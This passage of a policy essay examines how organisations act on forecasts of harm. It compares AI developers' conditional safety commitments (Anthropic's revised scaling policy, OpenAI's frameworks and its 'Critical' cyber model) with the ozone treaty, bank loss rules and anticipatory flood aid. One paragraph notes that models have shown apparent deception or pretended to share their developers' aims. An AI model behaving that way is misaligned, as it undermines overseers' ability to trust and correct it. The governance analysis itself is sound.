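The incentive also disappears if h falls below 22%, because the company then expects to break its promise before the delay becomes expensive. Competition makes each month of delay more costly, which gives the company a stronger reason to prepare, but it also makes the promise harder to keep.

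Some evidence suggests that companies prepare before their models reach a threshold. According to the Carnegie primer, Anthropic reported that its security and safety teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and adding security controls as its models approached its threshold for biological risk.

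Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, gives the most detailed account. He believes the company's policy made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with weapons. The work involved separate models that screen requests and answers, and needed help from many teams with other priorities. A public goal with the leadership's support gave those teams a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort, and he is an insider who offers no comparison with another company. His account is still good evidence that a commitment can change what staff do before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

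### The rules at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written conditional commitments into their safety frameworks. The table compares version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which the company planned to make more specific in later versions.

| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
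| What is the trigger? | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, and automated AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model may pose severe risks |
| Who decides that a model has reached it? | Anthropic | An internal advisory group, with the final decision resting with the chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse it | Google DeepMind |
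| Can the company change the rule? | Yes | Yes, by the same internal process | Yes; the text already listed planned changes |

The triggers differ in how precisely they describe a capability, and those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are fairly exact. For example, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. In AI self-improvement, one sign of the Critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row.

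Anthropic measures automated research in a similar way. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company's threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Such a definition is easy to understand but hard to apply in time, because a company may recognise the faster pace only after it has begun.

All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has reached a trigger. OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, can reject its advice, and can act without it. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

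At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect directors. Outsiders check every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. They must review a Risk Report only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will still be assessing its own work.

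Google DeepMind's 2024 text left the company more freedom than the other two companies' texts did at the time. It did not specify which safeguards each capability level required, so the company would choose them case by case. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further work "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

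OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions give OpenAI less freedom than a general right to respond to competition would, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

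Before OpenAI adopted this text, its limit on releases applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, so a model with dangerous capabilities could already qualify for release if its safeguards lowered the score enough. The change was therefore smaller than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones if it had taken precautions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praises the clearer structure but makes a better objection, that the sections on safeguards do not state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. Without that standard, almost any safeguard could satisfy the rule, and the trigger would not constrain the company much.

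### OpenAI reaches its highest trigger

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet specify the safeguards required at its most serious level, Critical. If a model reached that level, the company committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company needed a broader approach than the current framework, citing both Astra and the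 July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as its first Critical model and judged the company's new safeguards good enough for release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise is debatable. It specified stricter rules for security and monitoring in August, and it reported great cost and delay to its research. But OpenAI had committed to halt until a Critical standard existed, and some of Astra's training and testing continued under the new controls. It also wrote those rules while the delay was costing it money, which is when a company has the most reason to choose a standard it can meet quickly. The safeguards may not have been weak, but this incentive is why a commitment should specify them before the trigger arrives.

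OpenAI continued to revise its rules through the autumn. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before it moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release. These reviews are required even if a model has not reached a High or Critical level, so they are less vulnerable to errors in measuring capability, but they leave more to the reviewers' judgement.

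OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has its own update procedure. The company can revise that document too, but doing so wouldn't change its legal obligations.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to have a framework of this kind, and eleven others have since adopted one. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. More capable models required higher-level safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. In May 2025, it added safeguards from the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4.

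The promise always had an exception, which grew wider over time. As Williams and Freund recount, the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, when another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

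Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The company will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but most of the stronger safeguards, including protection of model weights against theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry. The earlier policy set strict future requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals did not match them, whereas the new one sets weaker requirements that Anthropic will exceed only if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead.

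Version 3.0 also removed the earlier of two thresholds for automated research, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had promised that, once a model reached that threshold, it would make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new version keeps only the later threshold, a model that could produce two years of progress in one year. In it, Anthropic recommends that the industry make such a case but does not promise to make one itself.

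In exchange, Anthropic promised the regular Risk Reports, which also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable, and not as hard commitments. It also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

The first of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change was competition. If it paused while others went on, less responsible developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In terms of the act-now-or-wait rule, the argument was that Anthropic's restraint would prevent only a small fraction of the harm. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and every leading developer can say the same about its rivals. Williams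 and Freund accept that the problem is real and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

The second reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because an honest assessment could lead to very expensive safeguards or a long pause. Wanting to avoid a delay gives a company a reason to prepare, but also a reason to conclude that the threshold is still some way off.

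### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, had argued for such a change since February 2025, and takes significant responsibility for it. In his view, the original policy was flawed because its higher safety levels set out what would make the risk low, regardless of whether a company could do it in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require enough security to stop even state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this so soon without pausing development, perhaps for years.

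He found that the urgency of the work on ASL-3 had disappeared. Teams could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or improve security step by step and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He also describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. He concludes that public goals work best when they are difficult but possible.

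His other main argument is that a company can fail to prove that a model is safe and still be unable to prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A pause begun without such evidence might persuade nobody, encourage rivals, and make Anthropic look alarmist.

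This is a strong objection to using a pause as a public alarm, but a weaker one to the safety margin itself, because a company that waits for evidence that convinces its rivals may act after the harm has begun. Karnofsky does not rule out a company pausing alone in the future, but he doubts that anyone can describe the right conditions well enough in advance to promise it.

### Whether it was ever a commitment

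Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, partly agrees with this defence. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as saying that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Habryka objects that the company had presented the policy as a promise. He recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company, and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

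Habryka's best evidence is a public exchange in which a critic wrote that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger has since explained that he meant the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. The policy did allow revisions. But people who ask whether a company will pause want to know what it will do, and they cannot learn that from a line the company can move.

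An Anthropic researcher described the new policy as a search for the most useful firm commitments. Habryka replied, "It's not a firm commitment if you are just playing around with different commitments." Thezvi concludes more broadly that Anthropic now offers only statements of intent, and that outsiders must decide whether they trust its leaders, but he thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. Williams and Freund also prefer that the company honestly revise a promise it would not keep. They already thought a pause unlikely, but they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

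Habryka is right that a promise its maker can rewrite is not binding in the ordinary sense, but it can still have some force. The revision took about a year of work and lost Anthropic some of its supporters' trust. A company will usually keep a promise if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards, which were expensive but possible, and changed its promise for the next level, where keeping it might have meant falling years behind competitors. A voluntary trigger is therefore likely to be weakest where the safeguard is hardest to build, which is the case for some of the most severe forecast risks.

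Nobody knows how much of the earlier work Anthropic would have done without the threat of a pause. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to motivate staff almost as well as that threat. The Roadmap is a partial test of this. If Anthropic meets most of the Roadmap's difficult goals on time, that would support his view. If it repeatedly replaces them with easier ones, the threat of a pause probably motivated staff more than he thinks.

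After dropping the promise, Anthropic still delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any safety incident. Thezvi had said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks may be too short to settle whether he was wrong.

### Triggers that a company cannot move alone

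Under one proposal, developers would act as if they had written conditional commitments several years ago, which would prevent them from moving their triggers as models get close. In 2020, for instance, people might have agreed to pause if an AI system showed what looked like deception or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, so under a *retroactive* if-then commitment companies should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and developers have put them in place.

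One weakness of the proposal is that someone who writes a commitment in hindsight can pick triggers that models have already passed, and no company would face consequences for breaking it because none made it. People in 2020 might also have set some triggers too low because they knew less about what dangerous models would look like. A more modest version seems useful, in which a company that revises its framework publishes how its current models would fare under the old one. Readers could then see whether the revision had let the company avoid a safeguard or a pause.

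Competitors could also adopt the same trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, had proposed shared limits on the capabilities of AI systems. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. The proposal aims to let companies keep developing stronger models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage, which would remove much of the need for an escape clause.

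Companies would first need a measure that works for all of them. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play, so for now each company would still decide whether to stop at them.

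## How organisations outside AI have responded to forecasts

AI companies began writing conditional commitments only in 2023, so there is little record yet of how they respond to forecasts. Other organisations have faced predictions of harm for decades. Research on firms, voters and engineers partly supports the common claim that organisations ignore such predictions and change only after something has gone wrong. But organisations acted before the harm in three well-known cases, involving the ozone layer, bank loans and flood relief. In all three, someone had an immediate reason to act. For bank loans and flood relief, that reason came from an arrangement that grew out of an earlier disaster.

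### Firms that search when they miss a target

Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) gave the standard account of why firms wait, drawing on case studies of business decisions and on computer models. In their theory, managers compare results with a target and look for better ways of working only when results fall short. They look first for solutions close to the symptom and to what the firm already does, and they stop when they find one that is good enough. Cyert and March also argued that firms avoid having to predict distant events by reacting to short-run feedback.

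The target itself moves. If A is the current target, P the firm's latest result and C the result of comparable firms, the next target is a weighted average of the three:

A(next) = a₁A + a₂P + a₃C.

A firm whose safety record worsens slowly may lower its target along with its results, and so never see a gap between the two large enough to prompt a search for solutions. A forecast of harm in five years creates no such gap unless someone turns it into a target for this year.

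Henrich Greve's *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998) found that American radio stations were more likely to change their format when their audience fell below its past level or that of similar stations, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't require a disaster, only that a firm fall short of its target, which can also happen because a rival has improved.

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses more than a dozen case studies and a set of simulation models to describe another obstacle to prevention inside firms. The title quotes an engineer at a car company. When a factory misses its output target, the manager can demand more hours of production or free staff to remove the causes of breakdowns. Removing the causes takes months or years to bring benefits, and output falls in the meantime because mechanics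 have to take working machines out of service. Skipping maintenance raises output at once, but the machines deteriorate later. Once breakdowns increase, staff have even less time for maintenance, a cycle that Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap.

Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how much their staff had been slacking. In one example, a manager presses staff for the equivalent of six more hours of work per person each week. They find two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees only the total, and so concludes that each person had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the real figure. Over the years the company promotes people who rescue late projects, and those people favour others like themselves.

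The chemical company Du Pont improved its maintenance, at least for a while, after comparing itself in 1991 with the best companies in its industry. It was spending 10–30% more than they were on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants were available for use 10–15% less of the time. Du Pont made the change because it had found a shortfall against competitors, not because it had had an accident. In Cyert and March's theory, organisations start searching for solutions when they find this kind of problem.

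A team at Du Pont built a simulation game that let staff experience, in a few hours, how costs rise before they fall when a plant invests in planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The adopting plants may have had keener managers, so the programme may not explain the whole difference. Company-wide cost cuts then took staff away and limited how far the programme could spread.

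An oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. One of its teams took two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery wastefully burning butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Some of the team had spotted the waste eight years earlier and already knew how to stop it, but nobody had given them the time to act or made them think they could.

### What voters reward

Elected governments have a similar problem, because voters appear to reward disaster relief but not preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined election results, federal spending and disaster damage for more than 3,000 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points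 for the president's party in that county. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness is worth. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1% avoided about $49.4 million of it. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million. Each additional dollar therefore avoided

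49.4 ÷ 6.7 ≈ $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than that, but they wear out, and the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Allowing for both reduces the benefit by about a third for each cycle, starting with the first, and the total over all future cycles comes to about $15.

This estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a single-cycle figure anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over the projects that officials chose to fund, and the best project they turned down might have saved less. But even at the low figure, the savings would more than cover the cost. The federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief from 1985 to 2004, and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

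Disasters did not correct the imbalance. Counties that suffered more damage received more relief, but no detectable increase in preparedness spending. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that the focus on relief had grown partly because critics had concentrated on the government's failure to help victims after events such as Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. The government did change after harm in this case, but mostly by paying more for the damage.

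Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want prevention, contrary to what many political scientists have concluded. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, when people were thinking less about Covid-19. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted relief put first. Before the survey mentioned either, 30% brought up prevention in their own words, almost as many as brought up relief.

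Respondents also said how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor. They were told that a governor who had raised disaster spending had paid for it by increasing taxes and cutting other programmes. Raising prevention spending still increased a governor's support by 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did.

Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums that state legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period. The sample is small and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster, but the results give no sign that voters dislike paying for prevention.

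The two studies can both be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, whereas few real voters hear about a flood barrier, especially one that has worked. Healy and Malhotra also found that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, earned no more credit than preparedness did. Voters may therefore be rewarding help that they can see and attribute to someone. If so, politicians lack an immediate reason to prepare mainly because voters can't easily see preparations, and politicians could make them more visible. Gilens and colleagues also cite research finding that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than about prevention.

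### Near misses that look like successes

Experiments suggest that people often find near misses reassuring, even though a near miss is a warning without the harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the manager who failed quite differently. According to a summary in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought the manager with the near miss deserved promotion more than the one who failed, although both had made the same decisions and only chance had separated the outcomes.

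Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect later choices. In one experiment, everyone received the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph describing near misses. That group was more likely to choose a risky option. The same probability of failure felt less dangerous to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of it. A warning system that only supplies better probabilities cannot correct this.

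The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, presented people with decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in the hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern held among people with different levels of expertise. Dillon and Tinsley worked on both studies, so the second extends their own research and is not an independent replication.

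The same near miss can often be taken as a sign of safety or of danger. If a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude that the house is well protected or that it was lucky. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one, and suggests that people who communicate about hazards should describe the harm that nearly happened as well as the odds.

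NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in 2003 because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without destroying it, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The article describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA recorded near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of its projects. The 2003 flight took place when near-miss reporting was low.

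Under the act-now-or-wait rule, a high chance of a timely warning is a reason to wait. These experiments suggest that an organisation should count only warnings its own staff would recognise. If staff would treat most near misses as proof that the system works, a useful warning is less likely than it appears, and the case for acting early is stronger.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

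Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The prediction was based on laboratory chemistry and the amount of CFCs industry was releasing. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss caused by CFCs.

Some organisations acted within a year of the 1974 forecast that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. In 1975 the household-products company SC Johnson announced it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and Oregon passed the first state ban on spray cans containing them. The US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted bans at around the same time. The European Community took weaker measures in 1980, capping its capacity to produce the two main CFCs and requiring a 30% cut in their use in aerosols.

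These were responses to a forecast, made before any ozone disaster. But companies also had immediate reasons to give up CFC aerosols. Many American consumers had stopped buying them, and SC Johnson could tell its customers that its cans were harmless to the ozone layer. Replacements such as hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and roll-on deodorants were already available and often cheaper.

Progress then stalled. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foams and electronics cleaning, and world production of the two main CFCs began growing again in the early 1980s. Du Pont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further American regulation receded. The forecast also became less alarming. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In March 1985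 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs.

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had not predicted this "ozone hole" because they left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out.

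People still disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the treaty was a preventive measure based on theory. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole when the treaty was signed, and the results of the research flights that linked it to chlorine came out only afterwards. Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole had created a sense of crisis even though negotiators officially set it aside. Litfin's account seems more likely, because the official forecasts had been getting milder for six years and had not led any government to agree to binding worldwide cuts.

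American producers had a more immediate reason to accept a treaty. In 1977, eight years before anyone reported the ozone hole, Congress had acted on a forecast and given the Environmental Protection Agency the power to regulate CFCs if harm could "reasonably be anticipated". An environmental group sued the agency in 1984 to make it use that power, and the settlement set a timetable for a decision. Producers then faced the prospect of rules that would bind them but not their foreign competitors. The 1977 law had therefore helped to make a treaty more attractive to them than the likely alternative, and in 1986 their main lobby group supported international limits.

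Du Pont had also made a conditional promise similar to those of AI companies. In 1975 it announced that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It did not specify what evidence would be enough or who would decide. When three senators asked the company to honour the promise in early 1988, its chairman answered that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. An international panel then reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere. Within three weeks of the chairman's answer, Du Pont, which by then expected to sell substitutes, announced that it would phase out CFC production.

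A forecast of ozone loss was enough to end the uses of CFCs that were cheap to give up. The others continued until there was an observed loss of ozone, a legal threat and a market for the replacements.

### Banks that must record expected losses

Accounting rules now require banks to act on forecasts every quarter. Before 2018 the international standard, IAS 39, allowed a bank to record a loss on a loan only after an event such as a missed payment. Banks could not recognise losses they expected from future events, "no matter how likely". This restriction was meant to stop banks from exaggerating expected losses in good years and using the surplus to raise their reported profits in bad ones. In 1998 the American bank SunTrust restated several years of accounts after the securities regulator objected that it had set aside too much for loan losses.

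During the financial crisis of 2007–09, critics complained that banks had recorded their losses too little and too late. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries asked accounting bodies to make provisions for bad loans reflect a wider range of information. The new international standard, IFRS 9, took effect in 2018. The American equivalent, known as CECL, began to apply to the largest listed lenders in 2020. Both require a bank to estimate

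expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed.

Under IFRS 9, a bank initially counts only defaults that may happen on a loan in the next 12 months. If the risk on the loan increases significantly, the bank has to count defaults over the loan's whole life. Under the American rule, it has to do this from the start.

For example, a bank might make a five-year loan of $100,000 on which it would lose 40% in a default. The chance of default is 2% in the first year and 8% over the life of the loan. Some months later, economists forecast a recession in the borrower's industry, and the bank raises its estimate of the lifetime chance to 20%, although the borrower has made every payment. The table shows the total the bank is required to have set aside at each point, ignoring interest and repayments.

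| | Old rule | IFRS 9 | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank makes the loan | $0 | $800 | $3,200 |
| Economists forecast a recession | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| The borrower defaults | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The final loss is the same in every column, but the new rules change when the bank records it. In the second row, the forecast alone reduces the bank's profit by $7,200 under IFRS 9 and $4,800 under the American rule. This gives managers an unusually direct reason to act now, because they have to report the forecast's cost even if they do nothing about it. The bank can argue with its auditors about the 20%, but it can't wait for the default before recording a loss.

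Covid-19 was the first large test. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, added $6.8 billion to its reserves in the first quarter of 2020, before most of the borrowers it was worried about had missed a payment. Government support then kept many of those borrowers solvent, and the bank released $5.2 billion a year later. The forecast had overestimated losses, but the mistake cost fairly little because the money had stayed in the bank.

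The test also showed how fragile such a rule can be. Critics had warned that it would make banks lend less at the start of a recession, when the economy most needs credit. In March 2020, just as the rule was about to become expensive for American banks, Congress allowed them to postpone it temporarily, but the rule survived.

Here the rule clearly came from an earlier disaster. Economists had criticised the old standard before 2007, but only a crisis overcame the fear that banks would manipulate their forecasts. Since then, banks have not had to suffer losses on a particular loan before preparing for them. Creating a general duty to act on forecasts after one observed failure is a more useful way of learning from harm than increasing FEMA's relief budget.

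### Aid paid before the flood

Humanitarian agencies have usually raised money after a disaster, when donors can see the suffering. The harm from waiting became clear in Somalia. In late 2010, forecasters began to warn of a severe food crisis, but most of the money arrived after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) estimated that about 258,000 people died in the crisis.

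Agencies have since developed "anticipatory action", which the Red Cross calls forecast-based financing. They agree in advance on a forecast threshold, what they will do when a forecast crosses it, and who will pay. They decided to try it because aid had come too late in the Somali famine and in many floods and storms.

In one of the best-studied cases, the UN's emergency fund had agreed by 2020 to release money for floods on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh when forecasts crossed set thresholds. Agencies would get ready if a forecast about ten days ahead crossed its threshold, and the fund would release the money if a second forecast, about five days ahead, did too. Both forecasts crossed their thresholds in July 2020. The World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of more than 23,000 households before the flood peaked.

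In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Families who received it were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had done less costly borrowing. Clemens Gros and colleagues (2019) had found that families who received a similar Red Cross payment before the 2017 floods had better access to food.

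Neither study was a randomised experiment, and the comparison households in 2020 received no payment. The results are good evidence that $53 helped families through a flood, but weaker evidence that it helped more than the same amount would have a few weeks later. The case for paying early depends on that second claim.

In this case, the agreement itself gives officials a reason to act before a flood. Without an agreement, an official who spends money on a forecast has to find a donor within days and then defend the decision if the river stays low. The agreement makes the money available as soon as the forecast crosses the threshold, and an official who did nothing would be breaking a plan that everyone had accepted. The agencies also argue about the threshold months in advance, when no donor is under pressure and nobody yet knows which district will flood.

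A threshold low enough to give useful notice will sometimes trigger payments for a flood that never comes. Families can still use the cash, so the waste is limited. False alarms may also do less to make people ignore the next warning (the "cry wolf" effect) than officials think, though this often worries them more than the waste. In 1996 many residents of South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions about whether to evacuate, according to a 1998 study cited by Dillon.

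Despite these results, anticipatory action has received about 1% of humanitarian funding or less. Donors still give mostly after disasters happen, and American governments likewise spend mostly on relief.

### Judging warnings in hindsight

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often organisations ignore good forecasts, because people remember warnings selectively. After a disaster, investigators search the files and nearly always find someone who predicted it. They have no reason to search for the other predictions that the same officials received and that proved wrong. Roberta Wohlstetter made this point about the Japanese attack of 1941 in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American intelligence had many signs of the attack, but they arrived among many others that pointed elsewhere, and it became obvious which ones mattered only afterwards.

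Knowing the outcome also changes how likely it seems to have been. Baruch Fischhoff (1975) demonstrated this in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told only some readers how each event had ended. Those who knew the ending thought it had been more probable from the start, and they judged different facts in the account to be relevant.

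In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for extra protection against a flood. About three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Another group was told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent. An organisation that expects juries to judge it this way has a reason to take precautions, but also a reason not to put its warnings in writing.

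People reinterpret near misses in the same way. Most people see them as false alarms until something bad happens, according to an article on interpreting near misses from AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists. The seven foam strikes before Columbia's last flight now look like obvious warnings, but many of the engineers who saw the shuttle return safely each time thought they were a maintenance problem.

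Successful prevention, by contrast, leaves little to see. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) at NASA had to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol to show what the treaty had achieved. In their model, where CFC use kept growing, about two-thirds of the ozone layer disappeared by 2065. Measuring the effects of Du Pont's maintenance programme and the payments in Bangladesh also required a comparison group. Most precautions have neither a model nor a comparison group, so nobody counts them as cases where an organisation acted on a forecast.

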